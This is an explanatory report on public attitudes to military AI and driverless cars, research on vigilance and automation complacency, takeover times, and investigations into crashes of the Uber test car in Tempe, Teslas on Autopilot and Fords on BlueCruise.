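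More recent polls followed a dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults for *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a memo by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. According to ITIF, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. ITIF opens the memo by accusing the Pentagon of "threats and ultimatums" against Anthropic, so its presentation of the results may be slanted.

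Another Morning Consult poll shows how much wording can matter. The company surveyed 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that sided with Anthropic. One question asked whether the military should have safeguards against using AI "for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons with no human oversight". *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) reports that 43% answered "definitely" and 23% "probably", or two-thirds in total. However, the question joins two subjects, so a person who objects to surveillance but has no opinion about weapons would also answer yes.

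Opposition to AI-enabled weapons weakens when survey questions mention a rival country. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that Gallup interviewed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 and found 48% against building such weapons and 39% in favour. When the question supposed that another country was developing them, support rose to 53%, and strong support roughly doubled to 25%. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, promotes American competitiveness in technology and so has an interest in this comparison. Still, the Cooperative Election Study found a similar pattern in 2020, when support for autonomous weapons was 2.31 for a mission of high importance to national security, compared with 2.03 in general.

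The Gallup and ITIF results are compatible. "AI-enabled" could describe a drone with terminal guidance whose pilot still picks the target, and a person can support building that drone while insisting on a human decision. These polls measure opinion about AI in weapons. None of them included a question about ordinary remotely piloted drones, which make up most of the drones that armies fly, so they cannot show what the public thinks of those.

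Hadlington, Karanika-Murray and colleagues held four online focus groups in Britain in May 2022, with 20 people aged 18 to 70, for *Public perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in Defence* (2024). Participants generally opposed letting AI make any final decision in defence, and they wanted someone to be accountable, whether the programmer or the person who ordered the system's use. But they also recognised that the humans they wanted in charge could build their own biases into the machine.

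Many of the volunteers described AI as something that works within limits set by people. One said it performs "certain functions that we tell it to". If so, a bad result would be somebody's fault, and a machine would be unlikely to surprise everyone involved. Twenty volunteers cannot represent Britain, and one of the researchers works for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. But a discussion can reveal assumptions like this that a survey offering only "support" and "oppose" will miss.

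The participants also held various misconceptions, and many assumed that the armed forces were already using a range of AI technologies. Americans seem to know little about their own forces' use of AI. In a 2026 poll by YouGov and the Institute for Global Affairs, part of the consultancy Eurasia Group, only 8% had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war with Iran, according to Mother Jones. The article also says that almost two-thirds had heard only a little and four in ten had heard nothing, but these shares total more than 100%, so only the 8% is usable. Opinions formed on so little information could change quickly. A Reagan Institute survey conducted from 4 to 12 November suggests that Americans have been growing more sceptical about military AI (Vlădescu, 2026, *Jumătate dintre tineri cred că statul Israel e inamic al SUA*).

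### What people fear

The comfort questions in Pew's survey and YouGov's table do not measure fear of unexpected behaviour, because people may be uncomfortable because they worry about taxi drivers' wages, not because they expect a robotaxi to swerve. Polls on who should take the final decision to kill have a similar limitation, since people can object morally to killing by machine even if the machine makes no mistakes. ITIF's survey included a question closer to unexpected behaviour, and 75% answered that AI technology was not yet reliable enough.

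For cars, the survey that came closest to asking about unexpected behaviour was by the insurer Allianz, which asked Europeans in 2025 whether self-driving cars might be unsafe in unpredictable situations. Business Motoring's *UK is most concerned in Europe about self-driving cars* reports that 74% of respondents in Britain, 71% in France and 69% in Germany worried about this. The question covers how a car handles surprises on the road, which is only one way it might surprise people. Allianz also has a commercial interest in how drivers see the risk, and its spokeswoman used the results to argue that the role of insurers deserves attention.

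Other surveys measure fear of losing control of AI in general, and publishers then report the answers as fear of driverless cars. Sostav's *60% россиян боятся беспилотных такси* ("60% of Russians are afraid of driverless taxis") describes a poll of 1,800 people by the firm Russian Field. The 60% are those who thought it was definitely or probably justified to fear that AI will escape human control as it develops. When asked about riding in a driverless car, 46% said they would accept and 42% said they would refuse, so at least some of those who thought the fear justified would still ride in one.

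In a survey reported by the carmaker XPeng, 61% of more than 5,000 people in six European countries named loss of human control as a leading fear of AI. XPeng may have an interest in this result, because it sells cars that assist a driver and its president concluded that it should "keep the driver in charge". The published figures also appear inconsistent. Auto Express' *Only 13% of Europeans would get in a self-driving car, survey finds* gives 13% for Europe as a whole, but 63% for Spain and 34% for Britain. If the national samples were of similar size, those two countries alone would push the average above 13%, so the percentages probably come from different questions.

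In *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News survey of 2,051 American adults in September 2026, most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. The survey covered AI models in general, so people might rank the dangers of armed drones differently. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 87% of respondents in Gallup's 2025 survey thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States. Human control of American weapons would not reduce that danger, and such an attack may work exactly as the enemy planned.

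About six in ten people in the 29-country study worried that AI would take over many human jobs. In the YouGov study, more than 60% of Britons thought driverless vehicles would be bad for employment, which Auto Express calls their greatest concern, ahead of safety. In Toronto, Liaison Strategies asked people for their single biggest worry. Only 12% chose lost work for taxi and Uber drivers, while twice as many chose how the cars would cope with a Canadian winter and 22% chose the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. The surveys differ in both place and question, and many people expect job losses without ranking them as their main worry.

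Researchers at the University of California San Diego found a clearer sign that worry about jobs is separate from reluctance to ride when they analysed the answers of 4,631 American adults on Pew's panel. About 85% of these adults expected driverless cars to cost jobs, according to KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026). People who knew more about automated vehicles, or had more education or income, were more willing to ride in them, but were also more likely to expect the technology to disrupt jobs and widen inequality.

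## Why people stop watching a machine that rarely fails

Almost two-thirds of Americans in a 2026 survey thought that drivers using Tesla's Full Self-Driving paid too little attention to the road. Psychologists have studied such lapses since the Second World War and have found them in trained people with strong reasons to concentrate, so laziness is a poor explanation. Someone watching a reliable machine rarely sees the failures they are waiting for, and learns from each uneventful hour that checking was unnecessary. They then start thinking about other things, lose track of their surroundings and, over months, get out of practice at the job.

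### Waiting for rare events

During the Second World War, British airmen flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips from German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies Press review of research relevant to tank crews, reports that the airmen missed more blips the longer they watched, even though they were highly trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

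In Mackworth's test, published in 1948, British military personnel watched a clock-like device whose hand moved in single steps and reported when it occasionally made a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour, and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Noyes notes that they also took longer to notice the double steps they did catch.

The longer people watch for rare events, the smaller the share they detect, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In a 1974 analysis, Teichner found that at least half of the total decline occurs in the first 15 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, reproduces results from three laboratories where signals came about every two minutes. People detected roughly 65 to 85% of them at first and about 50 to 75% by the end.

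Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call during the session or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Amphetamines helped for a while. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so carmakers probably can't rely on a warning in the owner's manual to keep drivers watching. In 1958, Jenkins found that a 30-second interruption every five minutes made the decline much smaller.

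Researchers still disagree about what declines. Many use signal detection theory, which allows two explanations for a missed event. The observer may have become worse at telling a signal from the background (lower sensitivity), or may want stronger evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). In many experiments only the criterion seems to change. False alarms fall along with correct detections, as if people had learned that signals are rare and adjusted.

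That adjustment is rational. If the consequences of a miss and a false alarm stay the same, an ideal observer should require evidence in proportion to the odds against a signal. Those odds are 9 to 1 when one event in ten is a signal and 999 to 1 when one in a thousand is, so the observer should require evidence 111 times as strong in the second case. The strength of evidence here means how many times more likely it is when there is a signal than when there isn't. Baddeley and Colquhoun found a shift of this kind in 1969, when they showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. When such rows were rarer, people detected a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms.

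A driver supervising a car faces a similar choice. The steering wheel makes many small movements, nearly all harmless, and grabbing it each time would be tiresome, so the driver waits to see whether the car corrects itself. If the movement is the start of a swerve, waiting uses up the time the driver had to stop it.

Some experiments do show a loss of sensitivity, such as Jane Mackworth and Taylor's in 1963, which used a clock hand that sometimes paused briefly. But *The vigilance decrement* raises another possibility, that the observer has stopped paying attention for a time. A daydreaming observer reports neither real signals nor false ones, which in the data looks much like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

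### Trust and the wandering mind

Mackworth's watchers had no help, whereas a driver in a Level 2 car (supervised automation) has software that handles almost everything. That help can lead to automation complacency, which means checking a machine too little because it has been reliable so far. A separate problem, automation bias, means accepting a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence, and is a particular worry with weapons crews.

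In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they described as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. They asked people to detect failures of an automated system while doing other work. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people using the constant system were substantially worse at detecting failures than those using the variable one, presumably because the changes in reliability gave people a reason to keep checking.

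When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability was constant. A better explanation than a loss of alertness is that people have limited attention, and when they are busy they take it away from whatever seems to work without supervision.

Many drivers do not treat supervision as their only task. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021), a doctoral thesis on keeping drivers informed, cites a literature review which found that people take up other activities during automated driving, both in simulators and on real roads, partly because of monotony and boredom. Missy Cummings, the Duke University researcher, suggested to Lowy in 2016 that smartphones had made people less able to tolerate boredom. Her example was everyone looking at their phones in the queue at Starbucks, so this is more a plausible guess than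 a finding.

A driver can also stop watching without picking up a phone, because the mind can wander while the eyes stay on the road. The vigilance decrement also occurs in listening tasks, where looking away doesn't make anyone miss a signal, so looking away cannot be the whole cause. The Volvo employees who let the car hit an object they had seen would have been rated as attentive by a camera that tracked only their eyes.

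### Losing track of the situation

A distracted driver lacks what safety researchers call situation awareness. The standard definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, is perceiving what is nearby, understanding what it means and predicting what it will do next. People who steer for themselves maintain this awareness in the course of driving. They check the mirror before changing lanes, so they know about the motorcycle behind them. If the car changes lanes by itself, the person in the driver's seat may not have checked the mirror.

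Even an alarm does not restore this knowledge. Rob Molloy, then the chief highway crash investigator at the National Transportation Safety Board, gave Lowy the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. Its airspeed equipment malfunctioned and the autopilot disconnected, which surprised the pilots. In their confusion they stalled an aircraft that could still fly. Both were trained and experienced, but they had to work out what was happening when they were already in trouble.

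Pandey tested whether vibrations could keep people informed about the road while they did something else. Participants played the video game Fruit Ninja in a driving simulator while the car drove itself. Some of them wore or touched a device that vibrated in different patterns for different road and traffic situations. They answered more questions about the situation correctly than people without the vibrations, and looked up from the game less often. However, the method can only inform people about what the car detects, so it cannot alert them to a pedestrian the car has missed.

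### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge connected these problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on industrial plants. She argued that automation can expand the problems with human operators that it was supposed to eliminate.

Her argument starts with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and so automates as much of the work as possible. In a passage reproduced in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018), an article for pilots, she points out that this leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The designer may have given little thought to helping anyone do them. The most important are watching for abnormal conditions and taking control when they occur.

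Bainbridge drew on Mackworth's experiments to argue that even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display properly when it rarely changes. The blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020) applies this point to self-driving cars. Taking control demands more skill than ordinary operation, because operators step in only when something unusual happens. Operators learn to manage a process by running it and seeing the results, and automation has removed most of that practice. They also need time to absorb the current state of the process, which they don't have in an emergency. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge as saying that removing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

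Designers make mistakes too, so removing the operator shifts some human error from operation to design. A later paper in an engineering journal, also called *Ironies of Automation*, builds on this point. People remain part of an automated system even without an operator, so human error is still possible.

Bainbridge's claim that physical skills deteriorate when people do not use them needs the most care when applied to cars. A plant operator may go for months without running the process by hand, whereas the owner of a Level 2 car still parks it and drives it through town. Ordinary car control therefore probably fades slowly, if at all. Few drivers practise emergency swerves at motorway speed, with or without automation. Loss of attention thus looks like the more immediate danger for motorists, though loss of skill would matter more to someone who learned to drive in an automated car and had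 rarely driven any other way.

### Failures without a warning

A silent failure is one the car does not detect, so it gives no alarm. The driver has to notice the danger, realise that the car will not deal with it and then act. Failures in supervised automation are normally silent, because software that had seen the hazard would usually have braked for it.

Eric Greenlee of Texas Tech University, Pat DeLucia of Rice University and David Newton tested how well drivers notice hazards in an automated car, according to Rice. They put 60 licensed drivers in a simulated automated car and told them they would not need the steering wheel or pedals. The drivers had to watch for hazards the car could not detect, which were vehicles stopped dangerously at junctions or intruding into their lane, and tell these apart from vehicles that had stopped safely.

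Over 40 minutes, the drivers' accuracy fell by 7 to 21%. Even in the first ten minutes it was at best close to 88%, so drivers missed about one hazard in eight although they knew exactly what to look for. DeLucia suggests complacency and the general difficulty of monitoring for rare events as possible explanations. The experiment can't separate the two, because the car was equally unable to detect these hazards throughout and all the drivers spent time monitoring it.

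George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, studied what happens when the driver has to act. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-way country road at a constant 50 km/h. In each of eight automated trials, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit them if the driver had not intervened. The researchers had told the participants that the system might cause collisions and that they would need to intervene.

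In half of these trials, the driver and the car steered together, each applying force to the wheel. In the other half, the car steered alone until the driver turned the wheel firmly enough to take over. When the car steered alone, drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations more slowly and came closer in time to hitting the motorcycle. This supports the Volvo specialist's preference for keeping drivers at the wheel.

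Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. With shared steering, they counted a reaction as soon as the driver's force opposed the car's. A driver already holding the wheel will resist an unexpected pull almost at once, perhaps before understanding what is happening. The margin before a collision, which does not depend on that definition, also favoured shared steering, but by only about a third of a standard deviation. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary because their volunteers were a small, uniform group from their university.

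The researchers also found, contrary to their prediction, that drivers reported feeling more in control in trials where they reacted later. A driver's confidence is therefore a poor sign of readiness. The reason for the finding is unclear, but the researchers suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like taking control than an early, small one.

### Failures with a warning

When the car warns of a failure, the driver doesn't have to notice it but still has to take back control. Most research on takeovers concerns this case, which is typical of conditional automation (Level 3). *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject published from 2010 to 2025. Takeover time is measured from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing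 the brake pedal past 10% of its travel.

An earlier analysis of 520 cases found that drivers needed an average of 2.72 seconds. Averages in individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so the 17 seconds that some drivers needed in the government study cited by Google is unusual but not unique. The distribution also has a long tail of slow drivers, so a carmaker that planned for the average would leave many customers too little time.

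How quickly a driver takes back control can depend more on the traffic than on what the driver was doing. In one of the reviewed studies, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than half a second at any traffic density. Reading may slow drivers more. In another study, younger drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds and older ones took 4.33 seconds, even though the situation was not urgent.

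*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) measured how long 38 drivers in a simulator took to complete a takeover after their first input. A recorded voice asked the driver to take control because a crashed car was blocking a lane or a pedestrian had walked into the road and stopped. Before the request, the driver had been doing nothing, chatting or performing a memory task. With no other task, drivers needed about 8.6 seconds from their first input to get past the crashed car or stop safely, and about 15 seconds for the pedestrian. The side tasks had no significant effect on these times.

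Chatting could still be harmful, because the timing started only when the driver touched a control and so left out any delay in responding to the voice. The drivers also rated the situation as less mentally demanding, and their own performance as better, after the memory task than after doing nothing. The task may have kept them alert, as the research on boredom would suggest, or the takeover may have come as a relief from it.

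Recommendations for how much notice a car should give before the driver has to take over range from 5 to 15 seconds. Researchers often test seven seconds, but one such study found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation. By comparing recommended notice with actual takeover times, Liang and colleagues calculate that drivers need on average about 2.65 seconds to respond and another six in reserve. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 270 metres in that time, so it would have to recognise a problem from that far away. This may be possible for the end of a motorway, but not for a tyre that falls off the lorry in front.

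More notice is not always better. Drivers tend to use the time they have, and a request to take over that comes long before any visible problem can seem like a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a suitable margin. This would help only with failures the car can foresee.

### A worked example

A car travelling at 70 miles an hour covers about 31 metres a second, so it travels about 78 metres while the driver supervising it glances at a phone for 2.5 seconds. If the car makes an error during the glance and the driver then needs the average 2.7 seconds to respond, the car travels another 85 metres before the driver begins to correct the error. The true distance would probably be longer, because the average comes from drivers who had been asked to take over.

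If the car made one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, this driver would encounter one about every 250 days, or once in 143 hours of watching. The laboratory signals came every two minutes, more than 4,000 times as often, and people still missed many of them.

Experience will also mislead the driver. Someone who glances away for 2.5 seconds once a minute is not watching the road about 4% of the time. At that rate, an error would begin during a glance about once in 16 years of daily commuting, after some 200,000 harmless glances. Those glances give the driver good evidence that glancing is safe, so the driver will probably start to take longer ones. A driver who spent half of every minute on messages would miss about half of the errors instead of 4%.

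Drivers can therefore supervise a more reliable car less well, but the car and driver together can still be safer. If the car makes *e* dangerous errors per mile and the driver misses a share *m* of them, *e* × *m* errors per mile go uncorrected. A tenfold cut in the car's dangerous errors makes the pair safer as long as the driver's miss rate rises less than tenfold.

If a car errs once every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 5% of the errors, one gets through every 20,000 miles. If the car then errs a tenth as often, but the driver becomes careless and misses 30%, one gets through about every 33,000 miles, which is still better than before. If the driver missed 60%, one would get through about every 17,000 miles, and the improvement would have made the car and driver together more dangerous. Complacency cannot cancel out this improvement if the driver already missed more than 10% of errors,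 because such a driver cannot get ten times worse.

To be worth using, the car and its supervising driver together must also be safer than a person driving by hand. Suppose, for illustration, that such a person makes one uncorrected dangerous error every 50,000 miles. The table shows what share of the car's errors the supervising driver could miss before the pair became more dangerous than that person.

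| Miles between the car's dangerous errors | Time between errors at 40 miles a day | Largest share the driver can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 days | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 25 days | 2% |
| 10,000 | 250 days | 20% |
| 50,000 | About 3.4 years | 100% |

The drivers in the Rice and Texas Tech simulator caught at best 88% of hazards in the first ten minutes. If they could keep that up, they would be good enough to supervise a car that makes one error in 10,000 miles. Volvo's employees, almost 30% of whom let the car hit the object, would not. Neither group would come close with a car that makes one error in 1,000 miles. The car in the first row fails so often that its driver has constant reason to watch, but the driver would have to catch almost every error. The car in the last row doesn't need anyone to watch it. The rows in between are the hardest, because the car still needs a good supervisor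 but its driver has little reason to watch.

### From the simulator to the road

A simulator session cannot measure how often people miss an error that occurs once in 250 days. In the Delft experiment by George and colleagues, every automated trial included a failure, and each trial lasted less than two minutes. People who expect failures that often should be more alert than a commuter who has had none for months. But drivers on a real road have a stronger motive to concentrate, because a real crash can kill people.

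Liang and colleagues cite data from four vehicle manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers in real cars. The average takeover time was 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the research literature. These drivers were probably company testers whose job was to watch for failures, so the short average may reflect their training more than the difference between real roads and research settings.

Drivers also have more to look at than people watching Mackworth's clock did. In experiments in the 1960s, Adams and his associates gave people between 6 and 36 sources to monitor, and performance hardly declined over several hours, although people missed some signals throughout. But when Jerison had people watch three displays at once, their performance fell from the first signal. According to National Academies Press, nobody had reconciled these results. A busy street may well hold a driver's attention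 better than an empty motorway. One driver in the Delft experiment reported feeling less responsible on a monotonous straight stretch. Motorways have many such stretches, and drivers use supervised automation most often there.

Some drivers stay attentive even when the average driver does not. They may partly explain why few of the lane changes Tesla counted came just after an attention warning. These drivers show that some people can supervise the system in some conditions, but a carmaker sells it to everyone, including the few who respond very slowly.

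Training might increase the number of good supervisors. Fisk and Schneider had people practise a detection task for several hundred trials until it became automatic, and their performance then stayed stable through the session. In other laboratory studies, people who had first practised with frequent signals later did better even when signals were rare. A company could give its professional test drivers this kind of practice. The owner of a supervised car gets the opposite kind, checking the road for thousands of miles without finding anything the car has missed.

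## Crashes of cars that needed a watchful driver, and attempts to enforce attention

Uber trained its test drivers for at least three weeks, including on a closed track where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians. Ordinary owners never get such training. Even so, one of the trained drivers was looking down when their car, under software control, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Investigators have since found similar lapses in attention among drivers of Teslas and Fords, and carmakers have tried to prevent them with sensors, cameras and alarms.

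### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9.58 that evening Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, at a place with no pedestrian crossing. A Volvo belonging to Uber was approaching at 44 mph on its second lap of a test route. Uber wanted its software to eventually drive the route without help, but it still relied on Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver alone in the car, to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

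The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the driver.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it predicted she would go | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Looking down |
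| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere and along the next lane by turns | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Looks up at about this time |
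| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors worked, and radar detected Herzberg when the car was still about 350 feet away. But the software kept changing its classification of her, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record it could not calculate which way she was moving, so it usually treated her as stationary. When it kept one classification long enough to predict a path, the path followed the traffic lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do, but she was walking across it.

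The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assumed that she meant to cross, because Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross the road outside a pedestrian crossing. To work out that she meant to cross, it would have had to track her continuously as a pedestrian. Uber had good reason to expect people to cross in the middle of a block. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its safety drivers routinely met people doing so, and its training course prepared drivers for it.

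### The delay before braking

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding Herzberg now required braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity. In such cases the software delayed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real, looked for another path and gave the driver time to take over. It did not alert the driver when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

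After the one-second delay, the software would apply its maximum braking only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. Vasquez therefore heard the alarm only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Besides the delay, Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, which probably also made the car hit Herzberg faster. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that full permitted braking, applied instantly 1.2 seconds before the crash, would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. With the limit but no delay, the brakes would have needed more than a second to reach full permitted force, and the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. After the crash Uber removed the delay and raised the limit fourfold.

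The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations on Herzberg's movements, and the factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scene on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle, and the same model of car avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

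### The safety driver and her employer

Vasquez told investigators that her own phone was in her bag and that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the car's route. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes, and records from a video service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the drive. While the car was moving, she had spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap earlier on the same stretch of road, without incident.

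When the software signalled earlier in the drive that it was disengaging, the driver took the wheel three seconds later, close to the average in research on takeovers. In the crash that killed Herzberg, the software gave no warning until it was too late. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

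When Vasquez began her training, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual on a laptop. In autumn 2017 Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It said a new tablet had made recording simple enough, and that using one person per car let it put more cars on the road. A second person might have spotted Herzberg, and Vasquez might not have watched television in front of them.

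Uber banned phones and could dismiss anyone who used one at the wheel. A camera recorded every driver, but managers rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a colleague. From April 2017 to February 2018 they caught 18 drivers using phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because checks were so rare, the true number was probably higher. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez, who had driven the route 73 times and won an award for her performance.

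The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board explains crashes and does not assign legal fault.

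In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and installed a camera system that alerted both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also reported that in a simulation of the Tempe crash, its newer software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The result is encouraging, though preventing a known crash is easier than foreseeing a new one.

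### Williston and Mountain View

Uber could film its drivers and dismiss them. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system (supervised automation), depended on customers.

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry turning across a highway in Williston, Florida, and went under its trailer at about 74 mph. Neither the car nor its driver, Joshua Brown, braked. NTSB investigators found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. They could not establish what he had been doing. The board attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to Brown's inattention, which it blamed on overreliance on the automation. It also criticised Tesla for a design that let him stay disengaged for so long.

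Walter Huang died in Mountain View, California, five days after Herzberg. Autopilot steered his Model X out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the motorway and an exit, then accelerated towards the speed he had set. The car hit the barrier at about 71 mph. A game was running on Huang's phone, and he neither steered nor braked, although he had told his family that the car had veered towards that barrier before. Knowing about the fault was evidently not enough to keep him watching for it. The NTSB blamed the limitations of Tesla's steering software and Huang's distraction and overreliance, and again found Tesla's driver monitoring ineffective. California had not repaired the crash cushion in front of the barrier after an earlier collision, which made the impact worse.

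After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to find better ways to sense whether a driver is engaged. It said most had replied with plans by the time of the Tempe report. By then it had again found overreliance, in a January 2018 Tesla crash in Culver City, California.

### Two crashes with hands-free Fords

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some motorways and uses a camera to check that they are watching the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes that killed three people within nine days in 2024. In each, a 2022 Mustang Mach-E hit stationary vehicles at night, and neither the car nor its driver braked or steered beforehand.

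In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, the Ford was travelling at almost 75 mph when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had been looking at the car's central screen and only briefly at the road. The Honda's driver was impaired by alcohol, which may have contributed to the crash.

In Philadelphia on 3 March, a Ford driver was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit when she hit a stationary car and pushed it into another. The drivers of those two cars died. This crash is weaker evidence about automation because the Ford driver was impaired, speeding and probably using her phone, and might well have crashed an ordinary car. The NTSB included alcohol impairment in the probable cause, but also concluded that overreliance on BlueCruise contributed to both crashes.

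In both cases a car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the obstruction moments earlier. An attentive driver would probably have taken the swerve as a warning. Ford's collision-avoidance system probably could not handle a stationary vehicle approached at motorway speed at night. A recent federal standard for emergency braking covers such situations.

The NTSB also criticised Ford's design of the system. Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking, and BlueCruise would run without the car's speed-limit assistance. Both features could have helped when the driver was not watching.

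### The Florida verdict

A jury, unlike the NTSB, can make a carmaker pay damages. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. While he bent to look for it, the car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was seriously injured.

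On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025). Tesla had argued that McGee was entirely at fault and pointed out that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The award against Tesla included $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million in compensation for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

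The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. On 9 July, Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama and Georgia, asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla owes $42.6 million in compensation, so the reduction would bring the punitive damages down to about $128 million. Business groups also want a reversal, including the insurers and technology firms behind the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*.

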